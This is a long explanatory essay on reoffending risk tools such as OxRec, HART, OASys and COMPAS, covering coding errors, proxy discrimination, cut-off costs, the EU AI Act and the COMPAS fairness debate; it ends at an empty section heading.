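An AUC of 0.68 is not bad by the standards of the field. Fazel and colleagues cite a Belgian study of the HCR-20, a widely used checklist for violence risk, that found an AUC of 0.60 in forensic psychiatry. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) report that OxRec reached 0.71 among 1,770 people. The 0.68 is therefore a reason to expect many mistakes from OxRec, but not to think that a rival tool would make fewer.

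Some of the drop may come from changed definitions. The Inspectorate found that the Dutch definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs differ from the ones the developers used to set the weights. In the Swedish data, a person had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also count voluntary work and looking after children as employment, so a full-time parent gets the weight for having a job. The developers estimated that weight from people with paid jobs.

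The Dutch test had a similar problem with alcohol. The Swedish records showed who had a diagnosed alcohol disorder, while the Dutch ones showed who was "drinking a lot". These definitions may pick out different kinds of people, even though they covered almost the same share of prisoners (22% and 21%). Fazel and colleagues accept that the definitions may have lowered the AUC and suggest that more precise ones could raise it. Their data cannot separate this effect from real differences between the two countries.

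### Two missing variables

The Dutch version leaves out two inputs that the Swedish version uses, migration background and severe mental illness such as psychosis. The probation service dropped migration background because it did not want to score people by ethnicity, and the Dutch test data had no information on either variable.

Dropping an input is complicated because the computer fits all the weights together, so each one depends on what else is in the formula. In an invented group of 1,000 people, the starting risk is 20%, unemployment adds 10 percentage points and severe mental illness adds 20. Of the 100 people who are ill, 80 are unemployed, compared with 320 of the other 900. The table shows how each kind of person's score changes when developers leave out illness in three different ways.

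| Person | Actual risk | Illness ignored | Illness ignored, then recalibrated | Weights refitted without illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, unemployed | 50% | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Ill, employed | 40% | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Not ill, unemployed | 30% | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Not ill, employed | 20% | 20% | 22% | 21% |

If developers ignore illness, every ill person scores 20 points too low and the group's average is 2 points too low. Recalibration corrects the average by adding 2 points to everyone's score, including scores that were already right. Refitting, which estimates the weights again from the start, raises the weight for unemployment from 10 points to about 13, because unemployed people are more often ill. The scores are then right on average for both unemployed and employed people, but ill people still score far too low, and only asking about the illness corrects that.

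The Dutch OxRec handles severe mental illness using the method in the recalibrated column. The software calculates every score as if the person had no such illness, and officers cannot enter one even if they know about it. The Inspectorate concludes that people with psychosis get scores that are too low. The more general question about mental health problems may capture part of the extra risk. Fazel and colleagues' formulas mark severe mental illness as missing only from the violent score, so the error is clearest there.

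The developers handled migration background differently. In Sweden, 30.75% of the prisoners had one, so the Dutch formula gives every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background. This is a reasonable way to estimate the average risk of a group, but it is always wrong for an individual by the standard of the original formula, which gives each person either the full weight or none.

The Swedish weight for migration background was negative (−0.1275 for general reoffending), meaning that migrants reoffended slightly less often than other people with the same answers. For someone outside prison whose other weights add up to zero, the Dutch formula with the full weight would give 40.7% with a migration background and 43.9% without one. In practice both get 42.9%. A change meant to prevent ethnic discrimination therefore raised the scores of people with a migration background, by about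 2 points in this example. Nobody has checked whether the Swedish pattern holds in the Netherlands, so it is unknown whether the change made their scores less accurate.

The Inspectorate says the developers should have refitted the model after dropping migration background, and it is right as far as accuracy is concerned. But refitting lets the remaining inputs partly substitute for the missing one, as unemployment did in the example. The most likely substitutes for migration background are neighbourhood and income, the two inputs that critics already distrusted.

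### Neighbourhood and income as proxies

A neighbourhood score can act as a proxy for ethnicity even if no officer records it, because in some Dutch neighbourhoods a relatively large share of residents have a migration background. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, made this criticism of OxRec in a Dutch law journal in 2020. According to Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*, he had two recent scandals in mind. A court had stopped the government from using SyRI, a fraud detection system, and the tax authorities had selected people for extra checks partly because of their dual nationality.

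The probation service replied, in an article written with OxRec's developer Seena Fazel, that the Dutch version does not ask about ethnicity. The responsible minister told parliament that the neighbourhood score reflects socio-economic status. Neither reply answers van Dijck, because a proxy for ethnicity works even when nobody records ethnicity, and a measure of poverty can also help predict where someone's parents were born.

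The article's better argument is that the neighbourhood score has an average effect of 0 to 2%, which limits the harm it can do. A 2-point change can move somebody from 49% to 51%, and so from medium to high risk, but only if they are near a cut-off. However, such a small effect also weakens the probation service's case for using the neighbourhood score. As the Inspectorate points out, an input with so little effect is unlikely to improve the predictions much, and the Dutch human rights institute accepts such inputs only if they do. Nobody has reported the effect of income.

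To find out whether OxRec discriminates in practice, researchers would need to know the migration background of the people it has scored. They could then calculate each score with and without the two inputs, and check whether people with and without a migration background who have the same score reoffend equally often. Neither the probation service nor the Inspectorate has done this. The Inspectorate established that the human rights institute lists both inputs as likely proxies for race or nationality, and that the service never met the conditions for using them. It therefore considers their use unlawful, but it did not identify anyone whose score was too high because of their background.

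Removing the two inputs could also make the scores less accurate. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, State Secretary Van Bruggen accepts that ignoring factors linked to reoffending may make estimates less realistic. The probation service could measure any loss of accuracy with the same comparison.

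### Three faults in the code

The evidence for the coding errors is much stronger. The Inspectorate compared the program with the published formulas and traced three errors through the software's version history back to 2018.

In the most serious error, the programmers swapped the formulas for people who were detained and people who were not. For someone whose weights add up to zero, this raised the calculated general risk from 43.9% (medium) to 55.5% (high) if they were not detained, and lowered it from 55.5% to 43.9% if they were.

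Assuming the rest of the calculation was correct, the published formulas show who changed category. People who were not detained rose from low to medium if their correct score was between about 24% and 30%, and from medium to high if it was between about 40% and 50%. Detained people fell to low if their correct score was between 30% and 38%, and to medium if it was between 50% and 63%. The swap mattered less for violent reoffending because the two formulas give closer results. With a total of zero, they give 21.9% and 18.3%, both medium.

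The second fault partly hid the first. The software classed people who had spent less than six months in detention as not detained. Because of the swap, it gave them the formula for detained people, which was the right one. In the Dutch test, 76% of the prisoners had served less than six months, and a programmer who corrected only the swap would have given all of them the wrong formula.

The third fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the score for general reoffending. The software used 0.512 instead of 0.571, which lowers the estimated risk by less than 2 points for somebody near the middle of the scale.

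### Did one person in five get the wrong category?

The Inspectorate ran a simulation to estimate the combined effect of the coding faults and the two missing variables. It compared the categories the Dutch software produced with those from the correct formulas.

| Category given by the Dutch software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
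| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The percentages behind the categories were never exactly right. For general reoffending, the software's figure was too low in 75% of the simulated cases, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2. The largest errors exceeded 15 points. For violent reoffending, the average error was about 1 point in either direction.

The report's summary says that OxRec would have given a different category in about 21% of simulated cases. An appendix explains that the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and counted each one once, regardless of how many real people it described. The 21% therefore doesn't measure the share of defendants who would have been placed in a different category.

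This makes a large difference for detention. Three of the four possible answers about time in detention are six months or longer, so most combinations include a long stay. In the Dutch test data, only about 13% of people had been detained that long. Severe mental illness is a yes-or-no question, so it would be present in half of the combinations, but only 3% of the Swedish prisoners had such an illness. The faults lowered the scores of people with long detentions and people with severe mental illness.

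The true share of wrong categories could therefore be higher or lower than 21%, and the finding that most wrong categories were too low may not hold for real people. The swap understated the risk of people with long stays in detention and overstated the risk of people who were not detained. People who were not detained made up 41% of the test data, about three times the share with long stays. If the probation service's cases roughly resemble that sample, the swap overstated risk for more people than it understated it for.

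The Inspectorate acknowledges that it did not investigate which cases were given the wrong category. The probation service has been collecting answers from real assessments since 2018. Running them through both versions of the formula would show how many people the coding faults moved into a higher category and how many into a lower one.

### The pause

The Inspectorate warned the heads of the probation organisations in July 2025. In the government's formal response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the justice ministry says the service repaired the swap that autumn and made some other changes. It does not say whether these included a fix for the fault affecting people with short stays in detention.

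OxRec stayed in use through the winter. In its entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed on 15 December 2025, the service calls the tool scientifically based and does not mention the faults. It does report that researchers are repeating the Dutch validation.

The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the Inspectorate's report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used it roughly 25,000 times between the warning and the pause. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), Van Bruggen attributes the delay to the time needed to agree new working methods for so many staff. Officers now estimate the risk of reoffending without OxRec, and a colleague may check the result. The service intends to bring the tool back after making the improvements.

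Static-99R and two related tools for sexual offences, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, remain in use. The Inspectorate found no coding faults in the three tools, but it also found no evidence that anyone had tested STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on Dutch offenders.

The ministry says nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults changed any officer's advice, let alone a court's decision, because the advice always involved human judgement. This is probably true of individual cases. Van Bruggen told Coenradie that the government knows of no one whom a court demonstrably punished too harshly because of an algorithm's estimate. That offers little reassurance, because such a case is unlikely to come to light if nobody can reconstruct the effect on a decision.

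It is not yet clear whether OxRec discriminates. The probation service is examining the neighbourhood and income inputs, and Van Bruggen says it will remove them only if they create an unjustified distinction between groups. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have published one.

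## How institutions decide which errors to accept

Correct code would give Dutch probation officers the percentages that OxRec's developers intended, but somebody would still have to decide that "high risk" starts at 50%. That threshold depends on how many people an institution is willing to restrict needlessly to prevent one more crime, which data alone cannot settle.

### The cost behind a cut-off

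Suppose a defendant has a chance p of committing an offence if the court does nothing. If the court intervenes, there is a chance of 1 − p that it does so needlessly, at a cost of C_FP (the cost of a false positive). If it leaves him alone, there is a chance p of an offence it could have prevented, at a cost of C_FN (the cost of a false negative). Intervening is the better choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

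which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the cut-off. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and one sixth, or about 17%, if a missed offence is five times as bad as a needless intervention.

The formula assumes that the scores are well calibrated and that intervening always works. If supervision prevents only half of the offences, the benefit of intervening halves, and the cut-off in the five-to-one case rises from 17% to 29%. The formula also assigns no harm to detaining someone who would have offended, however minor the offence.

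Institutions seldom publish how they weigh missed offences against needless interventions, but anyone can calculate the weighting implied by a cut-off. If a probation service intervened exactly where OxRec's "high" category begins, it would be treating one missed offence of any kind as equal to one needless intervention (a cut-off of 50%), and one missed violent offence as equal to 2.3 (30%). For Static-99R, the tool for sexual offences, the figure would be 4.1 (19.6%). It is reasonable to give more weight to violent and sexual offences, but that does not explain these particular numbers. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) calls such thresholds "essentially arbitrary", and Seena Fazel helped to develop OxRec.

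The same calculation applies on a psychiatric ward. In the Toronto study of the DASA, a first violent incident followed 3.6% of high scores. Even if the intervention always works, acting on every high score is worthwhile only if a missed incident is at least 27 times as bad as a needless intervention. That ratio is easy to accept for a talk with a nurse but much harder to accept for seclusion, so a ward that uses one cut-off for both is probably setting it wrongly for at least one.

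Kent and colleagues similarly suggest that many false alarms in policing may be tolerable if a high score brings help to a possible victim of domestic abuse, but not if it keeps an unconvicted person in custody. When there are too few specialists, however, helping someone because of a false alarm can leave another victim without support. British police grade domestic abuse cases with a checklist called DASH. Its author designed it to structure a conversation with the victim, but in practice the grade determines who gets specialist support, and victims graded below "high" typically get little or none. In one study that Kent and colleagues cite, officers' predictions based on DASH were not much better than chance.

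### One cut-off, two groups

The same cut-off can affect groups very differently. The table uses the 1,000 invented defendants from the first section, whose scores are perfectly calibrated. The base rate of rearrest is 34% in group A and 16% in group B.

| Cut-off | Needless interventions that equal one missed rearrest | Wrongly flagged in A | Wrongly flagged in B | Missed in A | Missed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
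| 50% | 1 | 30 (9%) | 0 (0%) | 100 | 80 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 120 (36%) | 30 (7%) | 40 | 60 |
| 17% | 5 | 240 (73%) | 150 (36%) | 10 | 30 |

At a cut-off of 17%, the court flags nearly three quarters of the people in group A who would not be rearrested. This share is the group's false positive rate. As the cut-off falls from 30% to 17%, the gap between the two groups' false positive rates grows from 9 percentage points to 37, but the ratio between them shrinks from about 5:1 to 2:1. An institution that wants to look fair can therefore report either the gap or the ratio, depending on which favours its cut-off.

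### Durham's preference for "cautious errors"

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, was unusually open about which errors it preferred. With the University of Cambridge, it developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), a random forest that rated people as low, moderate or high risk. According to Kent and colleagues, the force used it from 2018 to 2021. The developers called overestimates of risk "cautious errors" and underestimates "dangerous errors", and designed HART to make more cautious errors so that it would make fewer dangerous ones.

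Cautious errors could harm suspects. Durham used HART to help decide who could join Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution if they completed a rehabilitation plan. It was open to people at moderate risk but not to those at high risk, so someone whose risk was overestimated could lose the chance to avoid a criminal record.

The force's preference was also hard to revise, because HART's developers had built it into the model and officers saw only the resulting category. With a tool that gives a percentage, an institution can move the cut-off whenever its priorities change.

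In a 2018 article on HART, Marion Oswald and colleagues reported that the tool put about 63% of people arrested in 2013 into the right category. That figure gives cautious and dangerous errors equal weight, so it is a poor test of a tool designed to accept more of one to reduce the other. A better test would count each type of error separately and compare the results with the custody officers' own predictions.

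HART's inputs included the suspect's postcode. Oswald and colleagues recognised that this could create a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing. The campaign group Big Brother Watch also reported in 2018 that Durham had used Mosaic, a commercial product that sorts households into social types by postcode. Removing postcodes might not have solved the problem, because a complex model like HART can pick up ethnicity from other inputs, as Kent and colleagues point out.

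Durham police stopped using HART in 2021, apparently because of the resources needed to keep refining the model and meet ethical and legal requirements. This was a respectable reason to stop, and it suggests that police forces without the staff to maintain such a tool should not adopt one.

### Secret software: State v. Loomis

An institution that buys its software may not be able to find out which choices the developers made. US authorities have used COMPAS to assess more than a million people, but the company that owns it keeps the weights secret. Eric Loomis challenged this secrecy after a Wisconsin judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis had denied taking part in a 2013 drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges.

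In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that the judge had not violated Loomis's right to due process. Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his scores, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court also held that judges may not let a score determine a sentence. The reports they receive must include warnings that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that studies have questioned how the tool classifies minorities.

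This reasoning is weak because it assumes that checking the inputs is enough. A Dutch suspect could have confirmed all 13 of his OxRec answers and still received a score from the wrong formula. The Inspectorate found that error only because it could compare the code with published formulas. Warnings do not help a judge much either, since a judge who knows the weights are secret still cannot tell whether a particular score is too high.

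Publishing the code is most useful when the model is simple. In a regression, anyone can see how much each answer contributes. Kent and colleagues argue that publishing the code for a random forest would not show this, because nobody can isolate the weight of a single input.

### OASys and its replacement

The British government developed OASys itself, but it also keeps part of the system secret. The Ministry of Justice refused to give Statewatch the manual for assessors, on the grounds that offenders could tailor their answers to get lower scores (*Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, 2025). This is a fair worry for questions about temper or drug use, but not for past convictions, which an offender's answers can't change. Some offenders already withhold information without having seen the manual. Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner, told Statewatch that others had warned him that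 honesty about his problems could count against him.

Staff completed 476,474 OASys assessments in the year to 12 January 2025, and the database held 7,090,636, because staff had assessed many people more than once. One formula in the system uses sex, age, type of offence and number of past sanctions to predict reoffending. Other formulas also use the assessor's ratings of matters such as housing, employability, drug misuse and attitudes. Staff then combine the scores with their own judgement to reach a risk rating, which can influence bail, sentencing and the type of prison.

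A wrong entry in a prisoner's file can do damage for years. Prisoners told Statewatch that their files listed the wrong offences or facts about a co-defendant, and several Black and minority ethnic prisoners said that assessors had recorded gang links without evidence. One man who challenged his score said that staff treated the challenge as a sign of risk. These are individual accounts, and nobody has published a count of such errors.

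Kent and colleagues found no independent evaluation of OASys, and its developers helped write much of the published research. An official study cited by Statewatch found that significantly fewer people reoffended than the scores predicted. The ministry sometimes retests its formulas, and in March 2024 it changed the one for sexual reoffending as a result. The Dutch probation service had no schedule for retesting. The only Dutch test of Static-99R used data from 1995 to 2002 and did not check whether people with "high risk" scores reoffended at a high rate.

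Retesting is expensive, and an institution that doesn't retest will see no sign of a problem. In Canada, only a lawsuit, *Ewert v. Canada*, established that the prison service had a duty to check its assessment tools.

The ministry is replacing OASys with a system called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS), which it began piloting in December 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) reported in July that the switch was due during 2026, and described ARNS as partly a response to heavy workloads in the probation service. ARNS will produce risk assessments and sentence plans and send text reminders about appointments, and the government sees it as a base for adding more AI later. Faster assessments would be a real benefit, since probation staff once described OASys as "the worst tax form you've ever seen". But they may not be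 more accurate, so the ministry will need to test whether ARNS improves accuracy as well as saving time.

### The coin-toss podcast

Institutions also decide how freely their staff may disagree with a score. The Dutch probation service wanted its officers to be consistent and saw structured tools as protection against gut feelings and unconscious prejudice. It told officers that OxRec only supported their judgement and that they could depart from its score if they gave reasons.

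But its training also pushed officers towards relying on OxRec. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid quotes an internal podcast that told officers to use both OxRec and their own judgement, but added that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. For cases where OxRec gives a low risk and the officer thinks it is medium, the podcast suggested checking whether the percentage is within a point or two of the next category and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. This is partly reasonable, because somebody at 29% is hardly different from somebody at 30%.

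The coin-toss comparison is harder to defend. Kent and colleagues cite a review of 31 studies in which tools were generally more accurate than unstructured human judgement, but a person's judgement can be less accurate than a tool without being random. The officers also weren't relying on hunches, since they had already gathered information about the person's work, housing and attitudes by the time they ran OxRec.

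The software added to the pressure. Officers had to run OxRec for every suspect or offender they assessed, and the program copied the percentage and category into their report. It then prompted them for their final judgement while the score was fresh in their minds. It did not show which answers had raised or lowered the score, so an officer who doubted the result had little information with which to check it.

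In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, though they may have reached the same conclusion without it. Of the five officers the Inspectorate interviewed, some said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate, saved them some thinking and could decide doubtful cases. Others said that they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could depart from the score. The software used the wrong formulas throughout those two years, so some of the categories that officers agreed with must have been wrong.

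The service had also come to depend on the tool. When the Inspectorate considered recommending a suspension, the service warned that this would seriously disrupt its work.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit an offence "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits, as the law firm Wiggin explains. Profiling here means using software to predict someone's behaviour from their personal data. A system that predicted crime from only a person's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would probably be illegal. The ban took effect in February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no regulator had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions.

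The word "solely" allows for tools like OxRec. The Inspectorate concludes that OxRec looks like a banned system at first sight, but is legal because an officer makes the final estimate and considers other information. The service's legal position therefore depends on officers using their own judgement, so the podcast's message is a legal risk as well as a bad lesson.

Tools that fall outside the ban can still count as "high-risk", a category that includes AI used by or for law enforcement to assess the risk of reoffending. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how to apply the category. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not exempt a system from the category under the draft. Institutions and developers must manage the risks of a high-risk system, keep technical records, ensure that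 it is accurate and arrange for human oversight.

These obligations were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The current dates are:

| Type of system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| New high-risk tools for predicting reoffending | 2 December 2027 |
| Older tools whose design changes significantly after that date | When the change is made |
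| Other older tools meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

On this timetable, if the Dutch service resumes using OxRec before December 2027 and does not change its design afterwards, it does not have to comply until 2030, twelve years after it adopted the tool. Psychiatric software can fall under the medical-device rules if it meets their definition of a medical device.

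The 2026 regulation also weakened an existing duty. Institutions previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The regulation could also make bias easier to find, because it lets institutions that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to the systems' providers.

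New rules will achieve little if nobody enforces them. European data protection law already required the Dutch service to assess the privacy risks of its four prediction tools, but the Inspectorate found that it had not done so for any of them.

### Does a regression count as AI?

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, and people disagree about whether a regression formula from the 1970s counts as one. In Britain, where the Act does not apply, Statewatch calls OASys AI, while McClory-Tiarks and colleagues say it contains no AI. In the Netherlands, whether OxRec has to meet the high-risk rules depends on whether it counts as AI.

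The probation service argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. This argument fails because the Act's definition allows an AI system to adapt after deployment but does not require it to, and most machine-learning systems do not. The Inspectorate relied on another part of the definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction. It considers OxRec to be AI because a computer worked out the weights from the Swedish prison records.

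*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) finds this plausible but less certain than the Inspectorate suggests. The best argument against it is that people chose OxRec's inputs and decided how they could combine, so the computer only calculated the weights. A neural network, by contrast, can learn from the data that young defendants with many convictions form a separate group. But some spam filters also only calculate weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call them machine learning.

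If regression counts as AI under the EU AI Act, the Act could cover a great deal of ordinary statistics, including some formulas for predicting creditworthiness or which students will drop out. If it doesn't, the Act won't cover many of the tools that affect people's liberty, even though it lists predicting reoffending as a high-risk use. Excluding regression seems worse, because the high-risk rules apply only to listed uses, which already limits how much ordinary statistics they can cover. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide whether regression counts.

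The Inspectorate's distinction between AI and other tools is also doubtful. It decided that Static-99R and the two related tools are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues reply that those rules also came from statistical research, and that the exception for rules written by people seems meant for simpler software, such as a program that filters a customer database. The Act covers only "machine-based" systems, so a checklist may fall outside it when an officer adds up the points on paper.

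## Unequal error rates: the dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Loomis case, is also the subject of the best-known dispute about bias in risk assessment. In May 2016, a few weeks before the Wisconsin ruling, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. The two sides used the same records from one Florida county, and most of their figures are right, but they disagree about which figures show whether a tool is fair.

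### ProPublica's count in Broward County

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two thefts of about $80 each. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a record of juvenile misdemeanours, took a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. COMPAS gave her an 8 out of 10, which is high risk. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had spent five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted some tools and got a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing from a warehouse.

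Reporters could find a pair like this for any tool that is sometimes wrong, so the case against COMPAS rests on ProPublica's count, which *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. The sheriff's office in Broward County supplied the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release, and then searched court and jail records for new offences.

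The error rates are based on 7,214 of these people, whom ProPublica meant to follow for two years. ProPublica counted anyone booked into jail for a new offence in that time as a reoffender. Misdemeanours counted, but traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not. Both sides call this "recidivism", though the records show only arrests and charges.

COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's own guide says they interest supervision agencies more than low scores do.

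| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Labelled higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low risk.

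COMPAS's separate score for violent reoffending showed the same pattern, with a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white ones. Angwin and colleagues call this score "remarkably unreliable" because only 20% of the people it labelled higher risk went on to commit a recorded violent crime. That is too harsh, because violent reoffending is rare and the rate among people labelled low risk was only 8%.

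### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe starts from the score, because a judge knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. It measures the share of people labelled higher-risk who did not reoffend, which it calls the "target population error". By ProPublica's own counts, this share is 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so the label was wrong slightly less often for Black defendants. Similar shares across groups are known as predictive parity. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* criticizes ProPublica for choosing statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates.

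Northpointe also claimed "accuracy equity", meaning that the scores rank people about equally well in both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminologists who say they do not endorse COMPAS, checked this with ProPublica's data. Their paper, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reports an AUC of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white ones. It also compares how often people in each risk category reoffended.

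| COMPAS category | Any new offence, Black | Any new offence, white | Violent offence, Black | Violent offence, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% | 27% | 22% |
| High | 75% | 73% | 47% | 38% |

Black defendants reoffended at least as often as white defendants in every category. If the scores erred at all by this standard, they understated the risk from Black defendants.

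Flores and colleagues found that race added almost nothing to the prediction of a new offence of any kind once they had accounted for a person's score, age and sex. But the odds of a violent arrest were still about 24% higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, age and sex. This difference was not statistically significant, which leaves the question open, yet the researchers conclude that the score works the same way for both groups.

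### Objections to ProPublica's method and data

Flores and colleagues object that Northpointe designed the two reoffending scores for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on defendants awaiting trial. This is a stronger objection to Broward County's use of the scores than to ProPublica's test, because the county was using them on these defendants, and the errors affected them.

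They also object to the cut-off, since COMPAS has three categories and ProPublica merged two of them. But when they counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the error rates were still unequal. The false positive rate was 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 62% and 80%, respectively. The gap between the false positive rates shrank, but their ratio grew from about two to about three.

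COMPAS estimates how likely people are to reoffend, not whether they will. If 55% of people with medium scores reoffend, the tool was not necessarily wrong about the other 45%, just as an insurer has not necessarily miscalculated when a driver who pays a high premium never crashes. The term "false positive" obscures this, as does ProPublica's statement that the formula wrongly labelled people "future criminals".

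ProPublica also compared defendants of the same age, sex and criminal record, and with the same later behaviour, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Flores and colleagues reply that a difference in scores is not bias if it matches a difference in reoffending. Both can be right, because COMPAS scores come from a questionnaire that covers more than age and past crimes. If the other answers help to predict arrests, two people with the same record can have different scores without either score being inaccurate. ProPublica's comparison does rule out the explanation that Black defendants scored higher only because they were younger or had longer records.

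ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly says that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In ProPublica's own counts, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. The mistake comes from misreading the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders who got a higher score divided by the share of non-reoffenders who got one. The ratio is 2.2 for white defendants and 1.6 for Black defendants, so a higher score raises the odds of reoffending more for a white defendant. But Black defendants had a higher base rate of reoffending, so those with higher scores were still slightly more likely to reoffend than white defendants with higher scores.

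The data also have faults. ProPublica matched people to their records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 cases found the wrong match in 3.75%. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later showed that the reporters had made a more serious mistake in applying the two-year limit. They left out non-reoffenders whom they could not follow for two years, but kept reoffenders with equally short follow-up. This raised the overall reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%.

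The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did. But if the error rates stay the same and the base rate falls to 36.2%, the share of people labelled higher-risk who reoffended drops from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's mistake therefore made COMPAS look better than it was on the measure Northpointe prefers, but did not change ProPublica's main finding.

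### Why both sides' figures can be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two sets of figures are tied together by arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses four quantities, each of which one can work out separately for every group:

- p is the base rate.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in every group.
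- FNR is the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

Take a group of N people. Np of them reoffend, and the tool labels a share 1 − FNR of those high risk, which makes Np(1 − FNR) correct labels. Correct labels are a share PPV of all high-risk labels, so for every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives. The false positive rate is that number divided by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend, and N cancels out:

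FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend, and the tool labels 300 of them high risk. Those 300 are 60% of the high-risk labels, so the other 200 labels went to people who did not reoffend. There are 500 such people in the group, so the false positive rate is 40%.

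The base rate in the second group is 30%. The tool labels 180 of the 300 reoffenders high risk, along with 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 17%. The tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its high-risk label is correct equally often in both, so the false positive rates differ only because the base rates differ.

A tool with predictive parity therefore cannot also have equalized odds, meaning that both error rates are the same in every group, except in two cases. The first is when the groups have equal base rates, which makes it possible to meet both conditions but does not guarantee it. The second is when the tool never labels anyone high risk by mistake. Its PPV is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and it can still miss some reoffenders as long as it misses the same share in each.

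In Broward, p/(1 − p) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With their own base rate but the white defendants' PPV and false negative rate, Black defendants would have had a false positive rate of 38%. That is much closer to their actual rate of 44.9% than to the white rate of 23.5%, so the difference in base rates accounts for a large part of the gap.

The arithmetic makes some inequality unavoidable, but Northpointe could have chosen a different one. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS could have had equal false positive rates and equal PPVs if its false negative rate for Black defendants (the share of reoffenders it labelled low risk) had been about 70%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for instance by setting a separate cut-off for each group.

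### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

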